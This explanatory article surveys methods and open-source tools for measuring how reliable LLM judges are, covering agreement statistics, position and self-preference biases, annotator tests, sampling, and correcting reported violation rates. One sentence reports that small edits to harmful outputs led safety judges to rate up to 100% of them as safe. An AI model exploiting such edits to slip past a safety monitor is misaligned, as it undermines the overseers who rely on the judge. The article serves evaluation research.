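# Open-source tools for measuring the reliability of LLM judges

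## What an LLM judge is and what it means for one to be reliable

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, labels or ranks the outputs of AI systems in place of human readers. Developers use judges to compare chatbots and to grade open-ended answers that a simple program cannot check. AI alignment researchers use them to look for harmful compliance, deception or sycophancy in test transcripts. The verdicts are usually combined into a single figure, such as the share of conversations in which a model helped with something it should have refused. The accuracy of that figure depends on the accuracy of the judge, which several open-source tools now measure.

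A team might have 1,000 transcripts from a model under test and a rubric that defines a violation. People have time to read and label only 100 of them, so an LLM judge labels the other 900 and flags 72, or 8%. The true rate could be 4% or 15%, because the judge may have missed violations that a person would have caught or flagged harmless transcripts, and nobody knows whether these errors cancel out. To check the judge, the team can start by running it on the same 100 transcripts, without showing it the human labels, and comparing the two sets of labels. If the team chose those 100 at random, the comparison also indicates how accurate the judge is on the other 900.

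### The parts of a judge

An LLM judge is a model together with its prompt, rubric, output format and sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Researchers often name a judge by its model alone, but changing any of these components creates a different judge, and test results for the old one may not hold for the new one.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, kept the responses fixed, changed the judge model, and found that the size of the effect varied widely. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 0.463 to 0.617 when they replaced the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with the 4-billion one. Successive releases of another model series, MiniMax M2, differed by at most 0.022 on the pairwise tasks. They say a score also depends on the parser, the code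 that extracts a verdict from the model's text. In their own experiment with debating judges, the code recorded a win for answer A whenever the parser could not read a first-round verdict. The logs held no raw responses, so nobody could tell afterwards how often that had happened.

Rewording a judge's prompt can also change its verdict. In a small test of two judges on ten questions, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that switching between two prompts with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of the 20 cases. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, ran a much larger test with 25 judges. They compared how often a judge repeated its verdict on an identical prompt with how often it gave the same verdict after the prompt was reworded. Rewording lowered agreement by 0.181 when the judge gave ratings from 1 to 5, and by 0.034 to 0.057 on tasks with only two possible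 answers. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports a gap of more than 5 percentage points between prompt formats for one pairing of judge and tested model, but a second pairing did not follow the same pattern.

The number scale is also part of the judge, because changing it can change the scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini score the same responses on thirteen scales and converted all the scores to a range of 0 to 100. They found that 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from those given on a 0-to-5 scale. Rounding could explain differences of up to 10 points but hardly more, since whole numbers on a 0-to-5 scale are 20 points apart after conversion. Some of the scales were unlikely to be used in practice, such as 0.74 to 1.48, but switching to the ordinary 0-to-100 scale also moved 24.2% of scores on IFEval, a test of instruction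 following, compared with 5.0% on a set of maths problems.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at a sampling temperature of 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

The rubric sometimes has surprisingly little effect on an LLM judge's verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers reversed the meaning of the rubrics for 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a health-advice benchmark, and left the conversations and responses unchanged. A judge that applied the rubric would have reversed its verdict every time. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of pairs when the responses came from the model Gemma and 32.2% when they came from LLaMA. A language model wrote the reversed rubrics and the researchers checked them by hand. Bad reversals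 may still explain a few of the failures, but are unlikely to explain most of them.

### Verdict formats

A pointwise judge scores one response by itself, while a pairwise judge chooses the better of two responses to the same request. The transcript team needs pointwise verdicts, probably binary ones (violation or no violation). It should also write down which verdict counts as "positive", since here the positive verdict is the undesirable one.

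An ordinal scale, say 1 to 5, adds information about severity, but someone has to decide where on the scale a violation begins. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark for language models, uses judges that return both a label, "Aligned" or "Misaligned", and a rating from 1 to 9. The worst rating is 9, so an analyst who assumes that high scores are good would interpret the ratings backwards.

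Pairwise judges usually give a three-way verdict: A, B or tie. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared this format with pointwise scoring in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Pairwise comparison scales badly, because ten systems make 45 pairs for every question. Pointwise scores may miss small differences between two answers, and the researchers expected these scores to drift more when the judge model changes. They also tested adding a reference solution to the prompt, which GPT-4 had worked out separately beforehand. On ten maths questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases with the plain prompt and in 3 of 20 with the reference solution.

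### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if its verdict stays the same across changes that should not matter, such as a second run or a reworded prompt. It is valid if it measures what the rubric is meant to measure. A judge can be reliable without being valid. For example, a judge that passes every transcript is perfectly reliable but catches no violations. If 5 of the team's 100 human-read transcripts contain violations, this judge still agrees with the human labels on 95 of them. This is one reason researchers prefer measures such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. In *JudgeSense*, a judge that is wrong on every item still gets a perfect 1.0 if it gives the same wrong verdicts under both wordings. Bellibatlu and colleagues intended this, because they set out to measure stability and treat correctness as a separate matter.

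Real judges can be stable partly because they miss changes that should alter their verdict. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the style. Others changed what the claim asserted, for instance from an effect in one river basin to an effect in all basins, and human annotators decided which way the right verdict should move. With the judges set to a comparable level of stability, they kept their verdict after 94.5% of the stylistic edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. Most earlier studies had tested only whether judges kept their verdict when they should, and Chen and colleagues point out that a thermometer stuck at one reading would pass such a test.

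Validity can also fail because someone asked the judge the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study meant to count false assertions by cooperating AI agents. Its judge looked for any incompatible statement, so it counted an agent that reported a teammate's mistake as hallucinating. Three capable judges made the same error when the researchers scored them in the same way, so a better model would not have helped. The extra flags were also more common in one arm of the experiment than in the other, which biased the comparison. The transcript team could make the same mistake if its judge looks for "dangerous instructions" and flags a refusal that quotes the user's request.

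How much a systematic error matters depends on how the verdicts are used. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared thirteen judges that marked trivia answers from nine models as correct or incorrect. One was a crude program that accepted any response containing the reference answer. Its agreement with people on individual answers was mediocre after correction for chance, but it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. A uniformly strict or lenient judge can still put systems in the right order, which is enough for a team choosing between two models but not for one that wants to publish the 8% figure.

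### Position, verbosity and self-preference bias

Three systematic errors come up throughout the literature. Position bias is the tendency to favour whichever response appears in a particular position. Verbosity bias is the tendency to favour a longer response even when the extra length adds nothing. Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models.

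Position bias affects judges that compare responses, so the transcript team can ignore it as long as its judge scores responses pointwise. Teams that compare pairs won't detect it by running the judge twice with the responses in the same order. Norman and colleagues found two judges that gave almost identical verdicts on repeated runs but still strongly favoured the response in one position.

Verbosity bias seems to have shrunk. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with reworded copies of their own lists. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 8.7% of the time. Across the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested in 2026, the correlation between length and verdict stayed below 0.011. That figure comes from ordinary differences in length under a single rubric, so it is too early to call the problem solved. When Yang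 and colleagues deliberately padded answers, they still measured a verbosity bias of roughly 0.13 in the MiniMax judges.

Self-preference is the hardest of the three to measure, because a strong model's own answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) corrects for this by subtracting a trusted "gold" score from the score a judge gives its own response. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a judge is biased only if it favours its own inferior answer more often than an equally poor answer from another model. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that the bias persists when judges score responses against a rubric, which is a concern for anyone who uses a model to judge its own transcripts.

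### How the practice spread, and an objection

Others had tried language models as judges before, but a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues made the practice common. They built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots. On the first turn of MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. These well-known figures leave out ties, so they are based on only 859 of the 1,343 votes that compared GPT-4 with people. With ties included, agreement falls to 66% and 63%, where random guessing would give 33%. GPT-4 still agreed with an expert about as often as a second expert did. The study focused on helpfulness and, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledged, largely neglected safety. They expected the method to extend to safety with a modified prompt but did not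 test this.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that LLM judges were adopted faster than they were tested. It draws on measurement theory, the part of social science concerned with whether a score captures the intended concept. In that theory, random error lowers reliability and systematic error lowers validity. The paper argues that the field took for granted that language models can stand in for human judgment, are competent evaluators, scale and save money. It criticizes the first assumption most sharply, noting that researchers had validated judges mainly by correlating them with human labels, which were often of doubtful quality. In SummEval, a standard collection of rated summaries, people had scored fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries side by side. Later studies gave their judges different definitions of fluency and scales from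 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, but still evaluated them against the old ratings. The paper also cites work in which small changes to harmful outputs led safety judges to classify up to 100% of them as safe.

Their position paper reports no new measurements, and part of its complaint is out of date because large tests have followed, such as the roughly 541,000 judgments that Norman and colleagues collected. Its point about human labels has held up better. Chen and colleagues found that simple predictors using only surface features could reproduce 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. A judge can therefore score well above chance on such labels without assessing quality.

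### Running a judge and testing one

Some software for LLM judges runs the judge, and some tests it. A library such as llm_judge, which Zheng and colleagues released, sends responses to the judge and collects its verdicts. A team can use it for months without learning anything about the judge's errors. A testing tool examines the judge itself. For example, *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the RAND Corporation for stress-testing any combination of model and rubric. Testing tools produce several kinds of evidence, which help answer different questions.

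| Kind of evidence | Question it answers | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human labels | How often does the judge match people on items like these? | Needed |
| Statistical correction | Given the judge's error rates, what is the true rate likely to be? | Needed, for a calibration set (items with both a human label and a judge verdict) |
| Label-free tests | Is the judge consistent with itself, or with other judges? | Not needed |
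| Perturbation tests | Does the verdict change when an edit should change it, and stay put when it should not? | Useful for checking the edits |
| Shared benchmarks | How does this judge compare with others on the same items? | Usually supplied with the benchmark |
| Visual inspection | Where do the errors or disagreements cluster? | Useful |

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) proposes testing a judge in two phases. The researcher first checks whether the judge is consistent across prompt variations, and compares it with people only if it is. Testing in this order would save the transcript team from spending reading time on judges that are too erratic to use. The team would still need to read transcripts, because a judge that passes every transcript would also pass the consistency check, and only a comparison with the 100 human labels would reveal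 its errors.

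## Measuring agreement with human labels

To compare a judge with human labels, a team counts how often the two agree and in which direction they disagree. For example, suppose people label 20 of 100 new transcripts as violations, with "violation" as the positive verdict. Judge A flags 22 transcripts, including 14 of those 20.

| | People: violation | People: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
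| Judge A flags | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Judge A passes | 6 | 72 | 78 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of transcripts that the judge and people label the same way. Judge A matches the human labels on 14 violations and 72 harmless transcripts, so its raw agreement is 86%. A judge that never flags anything would still reach 80%.

Calculating Cohen's κ starts with the agreement expected by chance. People label 20% of the transcripts as violations, and judge A flags 22%. If judge A flagged the same share of transcripts at random, it would agree with people on "violation" for 0.20 × 0.22 = 0.044 of the transcripts and on "no violation" for 0.80 × 0.78 = 0.624. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.668.

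κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) ≈ 0.58

Judge A therefore gets 58% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. For the judge that never flags anything, observed and chance agreement are both 0.80, so κ is 0.

κ combines missed violations and false alarms into one number, and a team usually needs to know which of the two it has. Sensitivity is the share of violations that the judge catches (14 of 20, or 0.70). Specificity is the share of harmless transcripts that it passes (72 of 80, or 0.90). Precision is the share of its flags that are correct (14 of 22, or 0.64). Two common summaries use only sensitivity and specificity:

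balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 = 0.80

Youden's J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.60

Youden's J and balanced accuracy give the same information on different scales, since J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. Guessing gives a J of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

| Measure | Judge A | Judge that never flags |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's κ | 0.58 | 0 |
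| Sensitivity | 0.70 | 0 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 0.64 | undefined |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0 |

All of these are estimates from a small sample. The sensitivity estimate uses only the 20 transcripts with violations. The judge caught 14 of them, which gives a standard 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.85. The interval for specificity, based on 80 transcripts, is 0.81 to 0.95. A team that wants a more precise estimate of how many violations its judge misses has to find more violations for people to label, because extra harmless transcripts don't narrow the sensitivity interval.

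### What happens when violations are rare

Suppose judge A keeps its sensitivity of 0.70 and specificity of 0.90 while violations become more or less common.

| Share of violations | Raw agreement | κ | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| 2% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.80 |

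The judge is equally good in every row. As violations get rarer, raw agreement rises because harmless transcripts are easier for this judge, but κ and precision fall sharply. Two teams could correctly report κ values of 0.58 and 0.18 for the same judge. κ is therefore hard to interpret without the share of violations in the labelled set.

This is part of the case that Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, make for using balanced accuracy to choose between judges. Their concern is a common use of pointwise judges, which is to find out whether one model misbehaves more often than another. The rate a judge reports depends on the true rate as follows:

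reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

For judge A, the reported rate is 0.10 + 0.60 × the true rate. A model that commits violations in 10% of transcripts gets a reported rate of 16%, and a model at 20% gets 22%. The real gap of 10 points shrinks to 6 because it is multiplied by 0.60, which is the judge's Youden's J. A judge with a higher J preserves more of the difference between models. Methods for correcting a reported rate start from the same equation.

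Collot and colleagues also object to κ on principle, because it measures consistency between two raters without assuming that either is right, whereas a judge should be accurate. This objection holds if the human labels are correct. But human labels such as "deceptive" or "sycophantic" are often the majority opinion of a few people, so, as κ allows, both the labels and the judge's verdicts can be wrong.

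In one example, a safety test where 8.3% of responses were violations, a sensitive judge caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the harmless responses. A judge that was more cautious about flagging caught only 57% of the violations but passed 92% of the harmless responses. The cautious judge had higher raw agreement (0.90 versus 0.85), while the sensitive judge had higher balanced accuracy (0.81 versus 0.75).

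Their other example is less convincing. One judge catches 25% of the positive cases with a specificity of 0.975, while a stricter one catches 20% and has no false alarms. They prefer the first judge because its balanced accuracy is 0.61, against 0.60 for the second. But false alarms also add random noise. Suppose each judge assesses 1,000 responses from each of two models whose true rates are 15% and 25%. The measured gap between the models is 2.25 percentage points with the first judge, or about 2.0 standard errors. With the stricter judge it is 2.0 points, or about 2.3 standard errors, so the stricter judge detects the difference more reliably. When two judges have similar balanced accuracy and the behaviour is uncommon, the one with higher specificity may well be the better choice.

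Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, each used to rank five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked the models best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for raw agreement and 61.7% for F1, a popular score that combines precision and sensitivity. The simulation drew the judges' error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were worse than guessing. Real candidates usually have more similar error rates, so the advantage of balanced accuracy may be smaller for them.

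This argument depends on the judge making errors at the same rate for every model it assesses. A judge that favours its own outputs does not meet this condition, and no statistic computed from a single table will show that. A team with enough labels should calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model it compares.

### Graded scores and several raters

A judge that rates severity from 1 to 5 can be wrong by a little or a lot, and ordinary κ treats both as plain disagreement. Weighted κ gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with its size:

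weighted κ = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

Weighted κ usually penalizes a disagreement by the squared distance between the two scores, so an error of one point has a penalty of 1 and an error of four points has a penalty of 16. If every disagreement has the same penalty, weighted κ equals ordinary κ. Reports should include the weighting, because the same scores can produce very different values of κ under different weightings.

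Krippendorff's alpha has the same structure but works for any number of raters, even when some of them have skipped items:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average difference between ratings of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average difference between two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. In judge A's table, the labels differ on 14 of 100 transcripts, so observed disagreement is 0.14. Of the 200 labels in the pool, 42 are "violation", so two drawn at random would differ 33.3% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.14 / 0.333, or about 0.58, almost identical to κ. The two can diverge when the raters use the labels at very different rates, because alpha estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels, while κ keeps each rater's labels separate.

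Many studies of judges report a correlation instead, which can hide a consistent bias in the judge's scores. Suppose people give ten transcripts severity scores of 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, and a lenient judge gives every transcript one point less. The correlation is 1.0, although the judge never gives the same score as people. Unweighted κ is −0.27, and κ weighted by squared distance is 0.68. If a score of 4 or more counts as a violation, people find five violations and the judge finds two.

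Mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between the two scores, is 1.0 in this example. It is measured in points on the scale, so anyone who knows the rubric can tell whether the error matters. It doesn't show the direction of the error, so a team should also report the average signed difference, here −1.0. It also doesn't correct for chance. If nearly all transcripts deserve a 1, a judge that always answers 1 will have a tiny error.

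This kind of leniency is common. Thakur and colleagues found that the LLM judges marking trivia answers generally tended towards it. Leniency is most harmful when someone publishes the score itself or compares it with a fixed threshold.

### Agreement among people as the yardstick

Whether a κ of 0.58 is good depends on how well people agree with one another. If two careful readers of the same transcripts reach 0.60, judge A is doing about as well as a third reader would, but if they reach 0.85, it is far behind. A widely used scale from 1977 calls anything from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", but that is only a convention and doesn't account for the task's difficulty. At least two people should therefore label the same transcripts independently before anyone evaluates the judge.

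A judge's average error in points also needs to be compared with how much people differ on the same task. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports that the experts who rated summaries in SummEval differed by an average of 0.51 points on a scale from 1 to 5. People rating the quality of prompts on a scale of the same length differed by 0.84. A judge with an average error of 0.7 would do poorly on the summaries but better than a typical person on the prompts.

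In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA built a benchmark around this comparison. They collected 1,994 answers to questions about documents, and three trained annotators scored each answer against a reference answer as 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers then gave the same task to 54 language models. Each model scored every answer twice, switching the order of the answer and the reference the second time, and the researchers averaged the two scores.

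A model first had to reach a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 of the 54 did. For these, the researchers computed κ between the model and each annotator in turn and took the mean. They compared it with the κ between the annotators themselves, which averaged 0.801, and expressed the gap as a z-score:

z = (the model's κ − mean κ between people) / standard deviation of κ between people

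A model counted as "human-like" if its z was between −1 and 1, and 23 models qualified. Another four scored above 1 and counted as "super-consistent". The remaining nine passed the correlation filter but agreed with people noticeably less than people agreed with each other. GPT-4o was one of them, with a correlation of 0.818 and a κ of 0.728. Size wasn't decisive, since a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 came closer to the human average than any other model.

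The z-scores call for some caution and are harder to interpret than the κ values. Three annotators form only three pairs, so the standard deviation is calculated from only three values. The published z-scores also don't match the printed formula. With a human mean of 0.801, a model with a κ of 0.780 and a z of −0.04 implies a standard deviation of about 0.5, while one with a κ of 0.813 and a z of 1.45 implies about 0.008. Han and colleagues explain that the human average shifts with the model under test, but their formula averages only over pairs of people, so the model can't change the result.

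Han and colleagues leave open whether super-consistent models are more reliable than people or just insensitive to nuance. Another possible explanation is that these models give labels close to the consensus, which makes a judge look more consistent than any individual, whether or not the consensus is right. For example, if three people each dissent from the majority on a different 10% of items, any two of them agree on 80% of the items, but a judge that always gives the majority label agrees with each of them on 90%.

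The researchers have released their code, a public leaderboard and 200 of the human-scored samples. The benchmark tests how well models check answers against a reference, which is easier than judging answers in most alignment evaluations, where no reference exists. A model's place on the leaderboard is weak evidence of how well it would detect deception.

### The alternative annotator test

A comparison of κ values still leaves the team to decide how close is close enough. Calderon and colleagues turned that decision into a statistical test, with open-source code. It requires at least three people who have labelled the same items, and usually 50 to 100 items. For the transcript judge it works like this:

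1. Set one person aside, say Ann.
2. For each transcript, find the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as Ann, and the share who gave the same label as the judge. (For numerical scores, use the size of the error.)
3. Count the transcripts on which the judge matches the others at least as well as Ann does, and those on which Ann matches them at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
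4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's share is significantly higher than Ann's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance exists because a judge is cheaper than a person.
5. Repeat this for every other person, and tighten the significance threshold to allow for the several tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

The choice of ε can decide whether a judge wins. Suppose that on 100 transcripts the judge does better than Ann on 10, Ann does better on 15, and they tie on 75. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 85% and Ann's is 90%. With an ε of 0.20, the judge has to beat 70%, which it does by three standard errors, so it wins. With an ε of 0.10, it has to beat 80%, which it does by only one standard error, so the result is not significant. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.20 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators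 and 0.10 for crowd-workers, because expert labels cost more. Oddly, this gives a judge the largest allowance where the human labels are best. A team checking for dangerous behaviour may want a smaller ε than the default.

To compare several judges, Calderon and colleagues average each judge's share from step 3 over all the annotators. The result is the probability that the judge does at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator. They prove that a judge that always gives the majority label scores a perfect 1. The test therefore rewards agreement with the majority, so a judge loses points for correctly spotting a violation that most annotators missed.

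They tried six models on ten datasets. On every dataset except MT-Bench, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. GPT-4 had previously seemed to match human experts on MT-Bench. Results also varied within a dataset. For example, all the models that could read images passed on the colour of skin lesions but struggled with their shape. Adding four worked examples to the prompt usually helped, but asking the model to reason step by step lowered performance in 45% of cases. The models were of the GPT-4o generation, so the pass rates are out of date, but newer models still vary between tasks.

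*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same people label every item, which 11 of its 20 datasets failed to meet. It draws a random sample of items, with three human labels for each, and computes Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of each item's three labels with the judge's, computes alpha again, and repeats the procedure several hundred times. The judge passes if the replacement doesn't increase disagreement by more than 10%, allowing for random variation. For example, if people reach an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by at most 0.04.

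With step-by-step prompting, 18 recent models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. They passed in 95 (47%) when each model used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough for the test. One dataset also had reliable correct answers, which allowed a check on the test itself. On that dataset, eight of the nine judges that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate judges did.

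When human annotators disagree a lot, the original test becomes hard for any judge to pass, while the newer version becomes too easy because it allows a wider margin. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass the newer test once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using it when human alpha is under 0.2. Their conversation-safety dataset, DICES-350, is right at that limit. Four models passed on it when all the annotators were pooled. When the test was run separately for 13 demographic groups, three of the four failed among Latinx annotators, which shows that a safety judge can represent the average annotator well and still systematically disagree with one group.

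### When more than one label is defensible

All of these measures assume that each transcript has one best label. Suppose a user asks for a crime story and the model writes a burglar who vaguely explains how he opened a lock. A careful reader might find both "violation" and "no violation" reasonable under the rubric. If the form offers only those two options, the reader has to pick one, and the measures then count the other as an error.

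Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that forcing raters to pick one label can lead a team to choose the wrong judge. People and language models may settle doubtful cases differently, with people leaning towards "no violation", for example, and a model towards "violation". The model could share people's view of which labels are reasonable and still get a poor agreement score, while a judge with a worse understanding scores higher because it breaks ties the way people do. They prove that forced choices cannot in general reveal which labels people would have accepted, even if nobody makes mistakes. Adding an option such as "either is reasonable" solves this, as does asking people to tick every label they could defend.

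The paper's case study on toxic comments compared five models by how often each would make the same decision as people about what to block. Ordinary agreement picked the best judge if no more than 20% of the people who had answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". At 30%, it picked a judge that made the same decision as people 55% of the time, when another did so 84% of the time. The 20% and 30% shares were assumptions, because nobody had asked the original annotators which other labels they would have accepted. A later version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, and reports that standard methods selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than the best choice.

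These are worst cases, and many tasks are probably less ambiguous, but a team can check its own task with little effort. People could go back to the 14 transcripts where they disagree with judge A and mark those where either label is defensible. If five are, the judge has made nine clear errors rather than 14, and the rubric has a gap that a better model won't fix. They should also mark a sample of the transcripts on which everyone agreed, because some of those labels may have matched by luck.

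### Which transcripts to label

People usually have time to label only some of the transcripts, so the choice of sample matters. A random sample is the safe default, but it may contain very few violations. Labeling a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the passed ones finds more violations but inflates the judge's apparent sensitivity. Suppose judge A has processed 1,000 transcripts with the same error rates as before. It has flagged 220, of which 140 are violations, and passed 780, of which 60 are violations. If people read 50 flagged and 50 passed transcripts, they can expect to find about 32 violations among the flagged ones and 4 among the passed ones. The judge's sensitivity then appears to be 32 out of 36, or 89%, when it is really 70%. The team can correct this by weighting each transcript by the number it represents, which is 4.4 for flagged transcripts and 15.6 for passed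 ones. The estimate then depends heavily on the four or so missed violations, each of which counts more than three times as much as a flagged one.

Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, use other language models to choose a more representative sample. These models are cheap, so they can score every item along with the judge. The method then has four steps:

1. Measure the judge's agreement with the other models on all the items, using whichever statistic the team wants to estimate, such as Krippendorff's alpha.
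2. Draw 20 random subsets, each as large as the labelling budget allows.
3. Keep the subset on which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to the figure for all the items.
4. Have people label that subset, and compute the judge's agreement with them.

A random sample might by chance contain mostly easy items and make the judge look better than it is. The other models' scores make it possible to spot such a sample before paying for labels.

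Across four measures of agreement and 15 datasets, the method reduced the average estimation error by 18.7% compared with random selection. It needed 32.5% fewer human labels to reach the same accuracy. In a medical example, where experts do the labelling, Unell and colleagues estimate a saving of $1,041.67. The benefit was smaller when they only wanted to know whether a judge was above or below a required level of agreement, with the method beating random selection in 65% of comparisons. They provide the method as an installable package.

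The method relies on the other models finding the same items easy or hard as people do. If every model overlooks the same subtle kind of deception, their scores cannot show that a sample contains too little of it. The experiments also used correlations and similar statistics for graded scores, so the savings may not carry over to measuring sensitivity on rare violations. The chosen subset is not a simple random sample, so a team that also wants to correct its reported violation rate should keep a separate random set of labels.

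## Correcting a reported score for the judge's errors

A team that knows its judge's error rates can use them to estimate the true rate of violations. Write θ for the true share of positive items, q1 for the judge's sensitivity, q0 for its specificity and p for the share of items it marks as positive. With these symbols, the earlier equation for the reported rate becomes the following, where E[p] is the average value of p:

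E[p] = q1θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ) = (q0 + q1 − 1)θ + (1 − q0)

Unless the judge is perfect, p is a biased estimate of θ. False alarms and misses cancel out only at θ = (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1). When positives are rarer than that, false alarms outnumber misses and p is too high, and when they are more common, p is too low.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a judge that marks answers as correct or incorrect, with a sensitivity (q1) of 0.9 and a specificity (q0) of 0.7. Its errors cancel when 75% of the answers are correct (0.3 / 0.4). If 50% are correct, the judge reports 60% on average, and if 90% are correct, it reports 84%. For judge A, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90, the errors cancel when the true violation rate is 25%. Its raw rate is therefore too high whenever violations are rarer than that,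 as they are in many alignment evaluations.

Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

θ̂ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J. If judge A flags 15% of 1,000 unlabelled transcripts, the corrected rate is (0.15 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.60, or about 8.3%. If it flagged only 8%, the formula would give −3.3%, which software usually reports as 0. A negative result can come from sampling noise, or from the judge having a lower false-alarm rate on the new transcripts than on the labelled ones.

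### The uncertainty of a corrected rate

The corrected rate depends on three estimates (p, q0 and q1), and each adds uncertainty:

variance of θ̂ = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ̂)² q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ̂² q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²

Here n is the number of unlabelled transcripts, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of harmless transcripts and violations in the calibration set. For judge A, the three terms in the brackets are:

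| Source of uncertainty | Term | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rate, from 1,000 transcripts | 0.00013 | 11% |
| Specificity, from 80 harmless transcripts | 0.00095 | 83% |
| Sensitivity, from 20 violations | 0.00007 | 6% |

They add up to 0.00115. Dividing by J² = 0.36 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 5.6 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from −2.7% to 19.4%, or 0 to 19% in practice. The raw rate's interval is much narrower, 12.8% to 17.2%, but it doesn't account for the judge's errors and doesn't contain the corrected estimate.

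Most of the margin of error comes from the small calibration set. Running the judge on a million transcripts would only shrink the margin from 11.1 points to 10.4. Labelling another 320 harmless transcripts would shrink it to 6.4, while labelling another 320 violations would shrink it only to 10.7. Harmless transcripts help more because, when violations are rare, the corrected rate depends mainly on how many of the flags are false alarms.

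### Two open-source packages

ai-evals-course's *judgy* is a small Python library that applies the Rogan-Gladen correction. It takes three lists of 0s and 1s: the human labels, the judge's verdicts on the same items, and its verdicts on the unlabelled items. To get an interval, it bootstraps, which means that it repeatedly draws new samples from the data with replacement (20,000 times by default) and looks at how much the estimate varies. Its documentation uses 1 for a pass, but a team can use 1 for a violation if all three lists follow the same convention.

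The example in the documentation has eight labelled items. The judge gets three of the four passes and three of the four failures right, so sensitivity and specificity are both 0.75. It passes five of eight unlabelled items, a raw rate of 0.625, and the corrected rate is (0.625 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5 = 0.75. With so few items, the variance formula gives an interval from 0 to 1, so the example mainly shows how to call the function. *judgy* assumes that sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the formula divides by zero.

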